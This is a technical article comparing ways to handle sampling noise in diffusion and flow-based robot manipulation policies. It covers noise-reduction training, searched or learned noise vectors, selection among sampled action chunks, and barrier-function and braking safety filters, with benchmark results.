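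Small differences per decision can produce gaps of this size. If a can rollout has 20 decisions, noise that adds a 9% chance of ruining the rollout at each decision would reduce success from 71% to 10%. For the better policy, the added chance would be 2%. Neither study ran the other's networks on its own tasks, so quality remains a plausible explanation that nobody has tested directly.

Zero noise is also an unusual input for a network trained on random noise, because a vector of zeros is far from nearly every starting input it received in training. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues described earlier, Cosmos3-Edge failed completely with noise close to zero, though DreamZero-14B tolerated noise of a tenth the typical length. MIP avoids this problem because its first pass receives zeros throughout training.

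### Making the policy less sensitive to noise

Lee and colleagues keep the noise but reduce its effect with two corrections. These target a noise vector's tendency to push the robot the same way in every scene.

One changes the training. For every demonstrated chunk, the program blends the chunk with a noise vector z and also with its opposite, −z. The network estimates the clean action from each blend, and a penalty discourages the two estimates from differing:

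loss = flow-matching loss + λ·‖â(z) − â(−z)‖².

Here â is the estimate and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since both blends contain the same action, the network can reduce the penalty only by relying less on the noise.

The other correction is made while the robot runs and needs no retraining. For each movement channel, the program subtracts the noise's average over the time steps, so z̄ becomes zero. In the directional-bias formula, this removes the term g·z̄ and leaves only the remainder. It should also reduce jumps between chunks, since the averages of successive noise vectors no longer differ.

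On 2,000 simulated LIBERO rollouts with π0.5, the results correspond to these numbers of failures:

| Method | Success | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh noise | 93.8% | 124 |
| Zero noise | 95.7% | 86 |
| Average removed | 96.7% | 66 |
| Opposite-pair training | 96.9% | 62 |
| Both corrections | 98.6% | 28 |

Removing only the average did slightly better than removing all the noise. A gap of 20 failures could be chance, but Lee and colleagues also tried removing about the same amount of noise in other directions, and none of those helped as much. Using opposite pairs of noise vectors also mattered, since success was 94.9% when they applied the penalty to unrelated pairs instead.

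On the real arm, both corrections together raised success from 40% to 68% (from 20 to 34 of 50 trials). The overall gain is almost three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even though each task had only five trials. The hanging tasks did not improve, perhaps because the policy had not learned them well. The arm also stopped pressing down into objects, which could have damaged something. Of all the results in favour of reducing the noise, this one comes closest to showing a safety benefit.

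Too strong a penalty reduces success. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and other conditions, opposite-pair training raised success from 71.8% to 75.6% at λ = 3 but lowered it to 69.2% at λ = 30. Lee and colleagues suggest that a strong penalty interferes with matching the demonstrated actions, and warn that it may also suppress useful variety when a task has several valid solutions. This warning has a mathematical basis, because the penalty flattens the map from noise to action, and Datres and colleagues show that the steepness of this map strongly controls how many separate kinds of action a policy can produce with appreciable probability.

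### Scenes with several routes

An experiment in *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the danger of using the middle of the distribution. The network predicts 21 quantiles for each number in the chunk, from the 2.5% level to the 97.5% level. It is trained with the pinball loss, which for the quantile at level u is u times the size of the error when the prediction is too low and 1 − u times the size of the error when it is too high. At u = 0.5 both errors are weighted equally, which gives the median. The network computes all the quantiles in one pass, and the robot normally executes the medians.

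The quantiles also let Wang and colleagues choose how much of the distribution to sample from. On LIBERO's long tasks, sampling between the 10% and 90% levels gave 93.0% success. Narrowing the range to between 40% and 60% raised this to 99.6%, removing almost all of the failures. The median gave 98.6%. The narrow range's lead over the median is less certain, because it amounts to 2 failures against 7 in the benchmark's usual 500 rollouts.

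They then built two simple scenes, each with two demonstrations that began from the same observation and took opposite detours. In the scene without an obstacle, the median succeeded in every rollout, and two kinds of sampling succeeded in 92% and 95%. In the scene with an obstacle between the detours, the median never succeeded, and sampling succeeded in 6% and 13%.

| Method | No obstacle | Obstacle |
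| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 100% | 0% |
| Uniform quantile sampling | 92% | 6% |
| Density-weighted quantile sampling | 95% | 13% |

The obstacle scene confirms that a middle action can fail every time, as the toy example predicts. But it is weak evidence for sampling, because sampling from the quantiles still failed at least 87% of the time and ordinary flow matching never succeeded. The scene also used only two demonstrations, far fewer than a real policy would have.

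The median has another weakness when the network predicts it separately for each number in the action. Suppose that a robot has three joints and that the demonstrations are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), all equally common, where 1 means a joint moves and 0 means it stays still. The median for every joint is 1, so the robot moves all three at once, which nobody demonstrated.

Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, respond to the problem of several routes by using noise only when the robot has to choose. Their policy starts sampling from a blend of the robot's recent movements and fresh noise:

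start = (1 − w)·recent movements + w·noise.

A small network sets the weight w, between 0 and 1, for each movement channel according to the scene. At w = 0 the policy is deterministic, and at w = 1 it is an ordinary flow policy. To train w, Jia and colleagues look up demonstrations with similar recent movements and measure how much the next movements in those demonstrations differ. If the starting points vary less than the demonstrated movements, a penalty raises w. Otherwise the rest of the training tends to lower it, because recent movements are usually closer to the right action than noise is.

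In a simulated navigation task with four passages, a deterministic policy that started only from recent movements often got stuck near an obstacle. MARS used all four passages and kept w high mainly at the junctions. On four tasks with real robots, Jia and colleagues report that average success improved by 16.67% over flow matching and decision time fell from about 28 to 5 milliseconds. The gain in success is less certain than the gain in speed because the two grasping tasks had only ten trials per policy.

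This approach removes only some of the danger. Where the task allows just one movement, as when the gripper closes on a glass, a low w limits how much the noise can change that movement. Where the task allows more than one route, the noise remains, and a continuous policy must still map some of it to actions between the routes. The training also measures variety among demonstrations with similar movements, even if they come from different scenes. It may therefore treat two demonstrators who reach for objects in different places as one demonstrator with a choice, and the policy may keep noise that it doesn't need. And w depends on how much the demonstrators varied, not on how much harm a mistake would do.

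### Failures that repeat

A deterministic policy can still fail, and if it starts from the same state in an unchanging environment, it will fail the same way every time. Without the noise, the cost is C = h(s₀, ω), which depends only on the start state and the environment. If the environment isn't random either, the failure probability p(s₀) is 0 or 1 for every start. A start from which the robot used to fail once in ten attempts may become one from which it never fails or always fails.

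A deterministic policy can still hit the post. Suppose the policy passes the post on the left when it is in one position and on the right when it is moved sideways to another. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so at some position in between, the policy must command an action between left and right. The unsafe set now consists of observations instead of noise vectors. Whether the robot hits the post then depends on small differences in the post's position and on noise in the camera image.

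Measurements by Pan and colleagues suggest that regression policies are more sensitive to small changes in the observation than flow policies are. When the policies received object positions directly, measured sensitivity was 0.90 for regression and 0.45 for flow matching on Push-T, 14.07 and 12.43 on Kitchen, and 1.71 and 1.41 on Tool-Hang. A steeper response narrows the unsafe range of observations, but it also means a slight error in the observation can change the action more.

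Repeatable failure is worse for a fleet of identical robots, which would all make the same mistake in the same scene. It also makes retries useless unless something in the scene changes. With independent noise and a 10% chance of failure per attempt, three attempts in a row all fail only once in 1,000 times. Retrying helps with failures such as a missed grasp, but not with ones that can't be undone, such as a broken glass.

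A repeatable policy is easier to test. If noise causes a failure in 1% of rollouts from a given start, an engineer needs about 300 rollouts from that start to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With a deterministic policy and a repeatable environment, one rollout shows whether the start is safe, and the engineer can use the other 299 to test different starts.

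## The view that the noise should be chosen instead of drawn

An engineer can still set the noise vector z in a frozen policy a = G(o, z). Setting it to zero removes the randomness, but another value may work better. On this view, engineers should treat z as a control input and replace random draws with noise they have found to make the robot perform well.

The main argument for choosing the noise is that it takes less computation than retraining the policy. Retraining a diffusion policy with reinforcement learning usually means computing gradients through the whole chain of sampling steps, which *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* describes as computationally demanding and numerically unstable. Choosing the noise only requires running the policy forwards, so even a customer with no access to the weights could do it. However, it can only bring out behaviour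 the policy is already able to produce. The idea comes from image generation, where researchers found that some starting noise naturally turns into particular content, as Patil and colleagues recount.

### One vector for every decision

Golden ticket search, the method of Patil and colleagues, looks for a single noise vector to use at every decision from every start state. Its objective is

z* = argmax over z of (1/M) Σₘ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ⁽ᵐ⁾, G(oₜ⁽ᵐ⁾, z)),

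where m counts the M start states used in the search, t counts the time steps, R is the reward and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count less. In the hardware experiments, the reward was 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't.

The simplest way to search is at random. The program draws N noise vectors from the normal distribution, runs the policy with each one from the same M start states, and returns the vector with the highest average reward. The cross-entropy method uses the results so far to decide where to look next:

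1. Start with a normal distribution for each number in the noise vector, with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1.
2. Draw a population of candidate vectors from these distributions.
3. Run the policy with each candidate from the search start states and average the rewards.
4. Store the best candidate found so far.
5. Take the best few candidates of the round, called the elite, and move the distributions towards them: μ ← α·(elite mean) + (1 − α)·μ and σ ← α·(elite standard deviation) + (1 − α)·σ. A lower limit on σ keeps the search from narrowing too far.
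6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, then return the stored candidate.

Step 3 takes most of the time, and Patil and colleagues shorten it with sequential halving, which drops poor candidates early. For example, 16 candidates and 100 start states would normally need 1,600 rollouts. If the program tests 25 start states at a time and drops the worse half of the candidates after each batch, it needs (16 + 8 + 4 + 2) × 25 = 750 rollouts.

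Random search always returns an ordinary Gaussian draw, but the cross-entropy method can produce noise that is shorter than usual. The mean of five independent draws is only 45% as long as a typical single draw, and the candidates cluster around such a mean as σ shrinks. Some policies still work with short noise, but Cosmos3-Edge fails when the length is off by more than 5%.

After the search, Patil and colleagues test the winning vector and fresh noise on start states that the search did not use. This guards against choosing a vector that works well only from the search states. With a fixed budget, trying more vectors means testing each from fewer start states, which makes choosing such a vector more likely.

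On a real Franka arm, the held-out results were:

| Task | Search trials | Held-out trials | Fresh noise | Golden ticket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a block | 150 | 50 | 80% | 98% |
| Assemble a piston | 61 | 25 | 60% | 88% |
| Pick up a banana | 50 | 50 | 50% | 68% |
| Push a cup | 50 | 10 | 40% | 100% |

The block-picking search took about half an hour. The gain is about three standard errors, which is good evidence of a higher success rate. The result is much weaker evidence about rare failures, because one failure in 50 trials is compatible with a true failure rate from 0.05% to 10.6%.

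The best vector beat fresh noise in 46 of 51 simulated and real tasks. In three of the other five, fresh noise already succeeded every time. The largest gain in robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, was on Can, where success rose from 42.8% to 95.0%. The search budget for Can was 5,000 vectors, with 100 start states per vector. On Square, another robomimic task with the same budget, the best vector lowered success from 52.2% to 42.6%. On Threading, a two-arm task, success fell from 62% to 60%, which could be chance.

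### Why constant vectors differ so much

Some noise vectors make a policy fail almost every time. Patil and colleagues tried 400 vectors from 50 start states each on a simulated block-picking task, and success ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%. In their hardware search for block picking, they found one vector that succeeded in all 25 trials and another that succeeded in only one. In 50 further trials each, the first vector succeeded 49 times and the second succeeded twice.

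The probable reason is that a constant noise vector repeats the same push at every decision. Lee and colleagues found that a noise vector tends to push the robot in the same direction whatever the scene. If each push moves the gripper by about b, then 20 independent pushes typically add up to √20·b, or about 4.5b, while 20 identical ones add up to 20b. The policy can correct part of this displacement when it sees where the gripper is. The rest may ruin the task, or it may cancel an error that the policy makes regularly.

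The cup-pushing trials fit this explanation. With fresh noise, all six failed pushes stopped short of the mark, and with the golden ticket, all ten pushes reached it. A constant forward push would have this effect. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, and Patil and colleagues list the lack of a theory for why golden tickets work as a limitation of their method.

Repetition also makes the search risky. In the block-picking search, the robot failed in 24 of 25 trials with the worst vector. It only failed to pick up a block, but a search near people or fragile objects would need protection against vectors that repeatedly push the arm somewhere dangerous.

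The share of good vectors also varies widely. On Can, 2.5% of 200 random vectors did better than fresh noise, so holding the noise constant doesn't help by itself. On one task with π0, more than half did. If 2.5% of vectors are better, a random search of 100 has an 8% chance of finding none of them. Zero noise is worth including among the candidates because it requires no search, and Yi and colleagues reached 96% with it on a similar can task.

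Smaller searches produce less reliable results than the headline ones. Patil and colleagues repeated the search three times on each of seven simulated tasks, with 6 to 270 candidates per search. Three of the 21 searches returned a vector that did worse than fresh noise on held-out trials. On a carrot-moving task where fresh noise had a 72% success rate, the vectors from the three searches had success rates of 78.7%, 51.3% and 93.0%.

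A golden ticket for one task can also fail badly on a similar one. In LIBERO-Object, a set of ten related tasks, one vector succeeded every time on the task it was chosen for but never on seven of the others. In all three LIBERO sets tested, even the vector with the best average across a set's tasks did worse than fresh noise. Searching on two tasks at once worked better for opening and closing a drawer, where one vector raised the average success rate from 74.5% to 97.8%. A robot with many tasks would probably need a library of vectors and a reliable way to identify which task it is doing.

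### A new vector for each observation

A noise vector that depends on the scene should be able to outperform a constant one. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* introduced DSRL (diffusion steering via reinforcement learning), which trains a small network, the actor, to choose the noise vector z based on the observation. The large, frozen policy then turns z into an action chunk. During training, the frozen policy is treated as part of the environment, and the actor's action is z. Most reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore train the actor without changing the frozen policy.

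One version of DSRL also uses the fact that many noise vectors lead to almost the same movement. It trains two estimates of future reward. The first, Q(o, a), learns from the robot's experience how much reward tends to follow an action a. The second, Q′(o, z), learns to predict Q(o, G(o, z)) for random noise vectors z, which the program can run through the policy without moving the robot. The actor learns to choose the z with the highest Q′, so it can learn about vectors the robot never used. On one simulated task, the version without Q′ needed about twice as many samples.

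On a real arm, a policy for putting a cube in a bowl improved from 2 to 9 successes out of 10 after about 40 episodes of training. With π0, successes at switching on a toaster rose from 5 to 18 out of 20 after 80 episodes, and successes at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 to 19 out of 20 after 65. The reward in the single-task and multi-task hardware experiments was again 1 for success and 0 for failure.

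π0's noise vector has 1,600 numbers, and DSRL becomes unreliable when it has to choose all of them. Patil and colleagues found that it then failed to improve on the base policy. They explain that the reward estimate sees only a small fraction of such a large space. The actor follows the estimate's slope towards vectors that look good, and with little data these are often vectors whose value the estimate has exaggerated. Training then uses those exaggerated values as targets, which spreads the error. With 10,000 samples, there are about 6 samples for each of 1,600 dimensions but about 312 for each of 32.

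DSRL avoids the problem by choosing only 32 numbers, one per channel, and repeating them over all 50 time steps. Liu and colleagues found that this repeated, or tiled, noise sharply lowers π0's success, so training must first make up for that drop. Tiling may still work because it lets the actor directly control each channel's average noise, which strongly affects the direction of movement.

DSRL is also sensitive to the size of its networks, and it takes longer to run than random search. For a million simulation steps on a lifting task, Patil and colleagues measured 345 minutes for DSRL and 15 for random search. On π0 tasks, random search for a constant vector improved success about as fast per simulation step as tiled DSRL, even though a constant vector can't adapt to the scene. This suggests that much of the available gain comes from correcting errors that occur in every scene.

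LoRN (low-rank noise steering), the method of Liu and colleagues, keeps the number of choices small without repeating the noise. Before training, the program creates a fixed random matrix P with N rows and r columns, where N is the size of the noise vector and r is much smaller. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. At each decision, the actor outputs r numbers, u, which select a direction d = Pu/‖u‖ in the full noise space. The program mixes this direction with a fresh Gaussian draw ε:

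z = √(1 − s²)·ε + s·√N·d.

The steering strength s lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the length of u up to a limit. The fresh draw contributes (1 − s²)N to the expected squared length of the noise and the chosen direction contributes s²N, so the total is N, the normal value, at every strength. Keeping the total at N matters for Cosmos3-Edge, where methods that simply added a correction to the noise succeeded less often as the correction grew.

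LoRN used r = 32 to steer the 506,880 numbers in Cosmos3-Edge's video noise. Across ten combinations of world-action model and task, average success was 43.0% with fresh noise, 50.1% with DSRL and 69.2% with LoRN. Liu and colleagues then trained actors for GR00T N1.7 in simulation and moved them to a real two-armed robot without further training. The base policy failed all ten trials of putting a cube in a bowl, but succeeded in six with LoRN and four with DSRL. It also failed all ten trials of putting a marker in a cup, and succeeded in four with each method.

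If a share p of all noise vectors is good in a given scene, the chance that the slice spanned by 32 random directions contains none of them is at most (1 − p)³². This bound is about 0.08% at p = 20% but 72% at p = 1%, so the guarantee is nearly useless when good noise is rare. The theorem also covers only whether the slice contains good noise, and the actor still has to find it.

In LoRN, the noise depends entirely on the actor's output only at s = 1. Some randomness remains at lower values. At s = 0.5, the fresh draw has a weight of √0.75 ≈ 0.87, so a rare bad draw can still affect the movement.

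### Choosing among several draws

Other methods draw several fresh noise vectors at each decision, compute a chunk from each and execute only one. They need no search before deployment, but it is hard to tell which chunk is best before the robot moves.

*Geometry Guided Self-Consistency for Physical AI* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces KeyStone, which relies on agreement among the draws. KeyStone generates 4 or 16 chunks and splits them into two clusters, unless they form one compact group. It then executes the medoid of the larger cluster, the chunk with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster. Because the medoid is a chunk that the policy produced, KeyStone avoids averaging a left route and a right route into a collision. Encoding the camera images takes most of the time and happens only once, so the extra chunks add almost no delay.

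Success rates rose by 1.0 to 13.3 percentage points in seven combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was for GR00T N1.6, which rose from 50.0% to 63.3% on simulated tasks with a WidowX arm.

Going with the majority makes a bad chunk less likely when bad draws are rare, but more likely when they are common. If all bad chunks resemble one another, clustering separates them perfectly from the good ones, and ties break at random, then using 16 draws reduces a 10% chance of a bad chunk to about 3 in 100,000 but raises a 60% chance to 79%. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method can amplify an error when most of the draws are wrong. *RL²-VLA* (2026) raises the related concern that extra draws from the same policy may be variants of the same failure.

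TACO estimates a pseudo-count for each chunk, roughly how often something similar occurred in the training data, and executes the chunk with the highest count. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this "anti-exploration" in *Steering Vision-Language-Action Models as Anti-Exploration* because it favors familiar actions over new ones. In the version that *DiVeR* (2026) describes, a small network learns a prediction task on the training data. Its error is small for familiar combinations of scene and action and large for others, so TACO executes the chunk with the smallest error.

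Dai and colleagues compared the two methods on five tasks with π0.5. The success rate was 58.0% with single draws, 64.4% with KeyStone and 66.0% with TACO. Each task had 50 trials, so TACO succeeded only four more times than KeyStone. TACO also needs hundreds of hours of training on a high-end graphics processor for each task or robot.

SDN (selected diffusion noise) adds physical smoothness to the selection. Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Improvement of VLA Policies via Selected Diffusion Noise*, designed it partly to prevent "ghost-grasping", in which a robot misses an object but carries on as if it were holding it. Selection has two stages:

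1. The policy generates 12 chunks from the real camera image and 12 from a copy in which a black box hides the objects that matter for the task. If a chunk from the real image resembles those from the masked image, the policy probably isn't using the sight of the object. For each real chunk, the program computes its average distance to the nearest masked-image chunks minus its average distance to the nearest other real chunks. It keeps the three or five chunks with the highest scores.
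2. Among these, the robot executes the chunk with the least jerk, meaning the least abrupt changes in acceleration. The program measures jerk from four successive positions as aₜ₊₃ − 3aₜ₊₂ + 3aₜ₊₁ − aₜ and takes the root mean square over the chunk.

In simulation, average success rose from 63.9% to 72.6% with π0 and from 49.5% to 54.5% with GR00T N1.6. On two tasks with a real two-armed robot, it rose from 30% to 48%. The paper reports 20 trials per task, but the percentages are consistent with 30. If there were 30, the gain is about two standard errors. Choosing the smoothest of the 12 chunks without the first stage raised success to 47%.

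Selecting for low jerk comes closest to a safety criterion among the rules that need no model of the surroundings, since abrupt movements can damage the robot or make it unstable. But it is only a partial criterion, because a smooth movement can still hit a glass. The jerk score also measures each candidate chunk separately, so it doesn't penalise a jump from the previous chunk to the new one.

### Optimising the noise for safety

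*Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) presents INSPO, a method for choosing noise to satisfy safety constraints directly. INSPO works with one-step policies, which turn noise into an action chunk in a single run of the network, so it is fast enough to improve the noise repeatedly before each movement.

An engineer writes each constraint as a function cⱼ that is zero or negative when the robot satisfies it. For an obstacle, this could be the required clearance minus the actual distance. INSPO predicts the robot's path from the chunk and minimises

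J(z) = Σⱼ max(λⱼ·cⱼ, 0) + λ·(‖z‖²/N − 1)².

The sum penalises predicted violations, with weights λⱼ. The last term keeps the noise close to its typical length. At each decision the program starts with 8 to 32 noise vectors, half of them left over from the previous decision, and adjusts them all by gradient descent. After a minimum number of adjustments, it can stop once at least one vector gives a chunk whose executed part satisfies every constraint. If several do, it uses the one that has moved least from its original draw.

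Chen and colleagues tested this on tasks with obstacles that were not in the demonstrations. The share of rollouts that violated a constraint, over 50 rollouts per setting, was:

| Task | Single draw | Best of 32 draws | Optimised noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T, exact positions | 76% | 54% | 0% |
| Push-T, camera images | 84% | 78% | 0–4% |
| Can, exact positions | 94% | 86% | 0–4% |
| Can, camera images | 94% | 96% | 2% |
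| LIBERO-Spatial | 92% | 94% | 2–6% |

The ranges cover different numbers of noise vectors. Choosing the best of 32 random draws helped little because nearly all of them led to a collision. Gradient descent, however, could move the noise to values that random sampling rarely produces. On Push-T, moving the action itself out of the forbidden area still left violations in 24–28% of rollouts. Chen and colleagues attribute these violations to commands at the edge of the obstacle, which the robot could not follow exactly.

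The same problem affects optimised noise to a lesser degree. In tests with an obstacle, a real robot arm collided in 2 of 10 trials with optimised noise, compared with 8 with single draws and 6 with the best of 32 draws. Chen and colleagues warn that the arm may deviate from a safe planned path, so a safe plan doesn't guarantee safe execution. They also note that the robot needs a fail-safe for scenes where no noise vector gives a safe action.

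These experiments show that choosing the noise can steer a policy around a new obstacle. They provide less evidence about rare bad draws, because the obstacles stood in the robot's usual path, which made most ordinary draws unsafe. Even zero violations in 50 rollouts is compatible with a true violation rate of almost 6%. The method also requires someone to specify the constraint in advance and predict the robot's movement, which is much easier for a fixed obstacle than for a glass that might slip.

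### An objective for the tail

Only INSPO optimises safety directly. The other methods aim at task success or at something that tends to go with it:

| Method | What it optimises | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden ticket search | average reward | task success |
| DSRL | expected reward | task success |
| LoRN | expected reward | task success |
| KeyStone | agreement among draws | task success, indirectly |
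| TACO | familiarity from training data | task success, indirectly |
| SDN | use of the relevant objects, then low jerk | task success, with smoothness as a partial safety measure |
| INSPO | predicted constraint violations | safety |

A success reward is the same for a harmless failure as for a dangerous one. Suppose vector A succeeds in 98% of rollouts and breaks a glass in the rest, while vector B succeeds in 90% and misses the glass in the rest. Golden ticket search would choose A. The reward also doesn't account for harm in successful rollouts, which Fan and colleagues found often violate physical limits.

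To target the tail, the search needs a cost C for harm, such as peak contact force. For a constant vector, the cost of a rollout is C(z) = h(s₀, z, …, z, ω), and a suitable objective is

minimise CVaR_α[C(z)] over z, subject to an average success rate of at least ρ.

The condition on success is necessary because a robot that never reaches the object rarely breaks it. Without this condition, a search on the block-picking task might choose the vector that succeeded only 2 times in 50. If the cost C(z) is 1 when an unsafe event occurs and 0 otherwise, the objective becomes the probability of an unsafe event, P(C(z) = 1). For methods that choose noise at each observation, the same objective applies to the actor's weights instead of to a single vector.

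CVaR also has a form that suits gradient methods:

CVaR_α[C] = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)]/α }.

The best t is the cost that separates the worst share α of rollouts from the rest, and only costs above it contribute to the average. A search can estimate this from the rollouts it already uses to measure success. Patil and colleagues rescored stored rollouts for speed as well as success and found vectors with different trade-offs between the two. They could do the same with contact force if the simulator records it.

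The obstacle to choosing a safe vector is the number of rollouts needed to test it. A vector that causes an accident in 1% of rollouts has a 95% chance of causing none in 5 rollouts and a 37% chance of causing none in 100. To show with 95% confidence that a vector's accident rate is below 1 in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 rollouts without an accident. At that rate, the 500,000 rollouts budgeted for Can would test only about 167 vectors, and the one with the fewest accidents might have had so few by chance. Graded measures such as contact force make the search easier because engineers can also learn from near misses.

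Reinforcement learning on hardware has even less data to learn from. In the 80 training episodes that π0 needed for the toaster task, an accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per episode would have had about an 8% chance of happening even once. If it didn't happen, an actor that learns only from accidents would have no example to learn from.

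## The view that each sampled action should be checked before it is executed

An engineer choosing a safe noise vector has to measure how often each candidate causes harm, which takes thousands of rollouts if the harm is rare. Checking each action chunk before the robot executes it avoids that search. If the checking program finds a chunk unsafe, the robot samples another or stops, which delays the task but prevents the harm.

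Checking each action can add very little time. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of π0's chunks is unsafe and the robot makes two decisions per second. It then has to redraw a chunk about once every 83 minutes, and each redraw takes 73 milliseconds. Even a check that misses 1% of the unsafe chunks reduces the chance of an unsafe action in a 20-minute task from 21% to about 0.24%.

The argument for checking each action fails if the check misses the danger or if the robot has no safe alternative to the rejected action chunk. Published designs differ mostly in which alternative they use.

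### Barrier functions and reachable sets

A control barrier function assigns a number B to every state of the robot. B is positive where the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative where the state is unsafe. For a glass on a table, B could be the distance from the gripper to the glass minus a clearance of 2 cm. Requiring only that B stay above zero would let the gripper approach at full speed until it was too late to stop, so the usual condition also limits how fast B may shrink:

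B(next state) ≥ (1 − κ)·B(current state), with κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.3 and B = 10 cm, B must be at least 7 cm after one step, 4.9 cm after two and 3.4 cm after three. The gripper slows down as it approaches the boundary and never crosses it. A filter that uses this condition changes the policy's action only as much as needed to satisfy it. But the robot must be physically able to comply. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and can decelerate at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop, so B must account for speed as well as distance.

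Reachability analysis computes every position that a person, object or robot could occupy within a given time. If a camera locates a hand to within 1 cm and the hand never moves faster than 2 m/s, then after 0.1 seconds the hand is somewhere within 21 cm of the measured position. The analysis computes a similar region for the robot. If the two regions don't overlap at any moment, no collision can happen, whichever way the hand moves. The guarantee holds only if the assumed limits are correct, since a hand that moves at 3 m/s can leave the region.

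### Braking along the policy's own path

A barrier filter often steers the robot around a danger, which can take it to places that no demonstration covered. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid such detours with PACS, a path-consistent safety filter. PACS keeps the path that the policy sampled and changes only how fast the robot moves along it:

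1. The policy samples a chunk, and the program adds up its joint movements to get a series of waypoints.
2. A planner computes the fastest trajectory through the waypoints that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
3. About 1,000 times per second, the program takes the next short piece of this trajectory and attaches a braking motion that stops the robot on the same path.
4. Reachability analysis checks the combined motion against the measured positions of people and objects.
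5. If the motion passes, the robot executes the short piece. Otherwise it executes the braking motion that passed most recently.

The robot starts with a verified way to stop and moves on only after verifying the next one, so it can always stop safely. Braking also does little to disrupt the policy, because its inputs are camera images and joint angles without speeds, and these are much the same whether the robot moves slowly or quickly.

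In three simulated robomimic tasks with a ball moving across the table, average success was 72% with a version of PACS that allows gentle contact, 69% with a stricter version that allows none while the robot is moving, and 4% with a barrier filter. With the planner but no safety check, success was 70%, so the braking had little effect on success. On a real arm that sorted blocks while a person reached into the workspace, success was 80% with PACS and 43% with the barrier filter, a gap of about three standard errors with 30 rollouts for each. Across three tasks on the real arm, the unfiltered policies broke a safety limit in every rollout, and the policies with PACS never did.

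These experiments tested PACS against moving people and objects, not against rare noise draws. The mechanism should also work for a draw that sends the arm towards a glass, because the robot would brake on its path and the policy would draw again. But Römer and colleagues leave static and nearly static obstacles to future work, and a glass on a table is static. Once the robot has stopped in front of the glass, it can continue only if a later draw leads somewhere else, and braking doesn't make such a draw more likely.

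### Choosing among certified chunks

A generative policy can propose many different chunks for the same scene, so a robot can often replace an unsafe chunk with a safe one from the same policy. Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), in *Certify, Then Select*, use this in CAST (certified action selection at test time). At each decision:

1. The program draws N noise vectors and computes a chunk from each.
2. It predicts where each chunk would take the robot, forecasts where any obstacle will be, and keeps only the chunks that pass a certificate.
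3. The robot executes the certified chunk with the highest predicted chance of completing the task. The prediction, called the critic, is the average of five small networks.
4. If no chunk passes, the robot falls back on a filter's correction of one of the chunks or on a backup motion such as braking.

The certificate is a barrier condition with safety margins. For every step j of the chunk, it requires

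B(predicted robot, forecast obstacle) − δ − q ≥ (1 − κ)ʲ·B₀.

Here B₀ is the value of B at the start of the chunk, δ allows for errors in predicting the robot, and q allows for errors in forecasting the obstacle. Conformal calibration on past forecasts can set q. The critic ranks only chunks that have passed the check, so its errors can make the robot fail at the task but can't make a certified chunk unsafe.

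If a share β of the policy's chunks would pass the check, the chance that at least one of N draws passes is 1 − (1 − β)ᴺ. With β = 0.3 and N = 8, this is 94%, so a rollout with 100 such decisions would include about six without a chunk that passes. When unsafe draws are rare, however, β is close to 1 and two draws are almost always enough. A rare bad draw in an ordinary scene is therefore harder to recognise than to replace.

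Selecting also keeps the robot closer to the policy's own behaviour than filtering does. Moroncelli and Roveda compare both with the policy conditioned on feasibility, the distribution that results from redrawing until a chunk passes. They measure the difference by relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, in nats. The executed chunk is one of the N draws whatever the critic does, so selection can't make any kind of certified chunk more than N times as likely as it is under the conditioned policy. The relative entropy is therefore at most log N, or 2.1 nats for N = 8. A filter that projects unsafe chunks onto the boundary of the safe set can produce chunks outside the policy's support, where the policy has zero probability, which makes the relative entropy infinite.

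Even an edit of a thousandth of a millimetre produces an infinite value, so an infinite value is less alarming than it sounds. The factor of N is more informative about tail risk. If 1 in every 10,000 certified chunks carries a danger that the certificate misses, ranking eight draws can raise that share to at most 8 in 10,000, even if the critic scores those chunks highest.

Moroncelli and Roveda tested CAST on Can, with 200 rollouts for each of five constraints that the policy had never met in training. Every method faced the same 200 scenarios. Joint success means that the robot completed the task and kept the constraint throughout:

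| Method | Moving obstacle | Fast obstacle | Effort budget | Ceiling and wall | Pillar | Worst violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen policy | 34% | 28% | 0% | 8% | 17% | 73.5% |
| Output filter | 61% | 49% | 37% | 47% | 53% | 2.5% |
| Optimised noise | 59% | 43% | 26% | 42% | 47% | 1.5% |
| Selection without a critic | 60% | 53% | 39% | 47% | 49% | 1.5% |
| Select, then filter | 89% | 81% | 46% | 72% | 86% | 1.5% |
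| CAST | 89% | 85% | 70% | 79% | 86% | 0.5% |

All the checks greatly reduced violations. The gap between the filter and CAST is less certain, because the filter had five violations in 200 rollouts (2.5%) and CAST had one (0.5%), and one violation in 200 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

Most of CAST's lead in joint success comes from the critic. With no constraint, this policy completes the task in only 56% of rollouts, and using the critic to choose the highest-scoring of eight chunks raises that to 91%. Without a critic, selection did about as well as the filter. Drawing more chunks also helped only up to a point. In a separate test with a moving obstacle, joint success was 87% with two draws and 77% with 32, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a poor chunk that the critic scores too highly.

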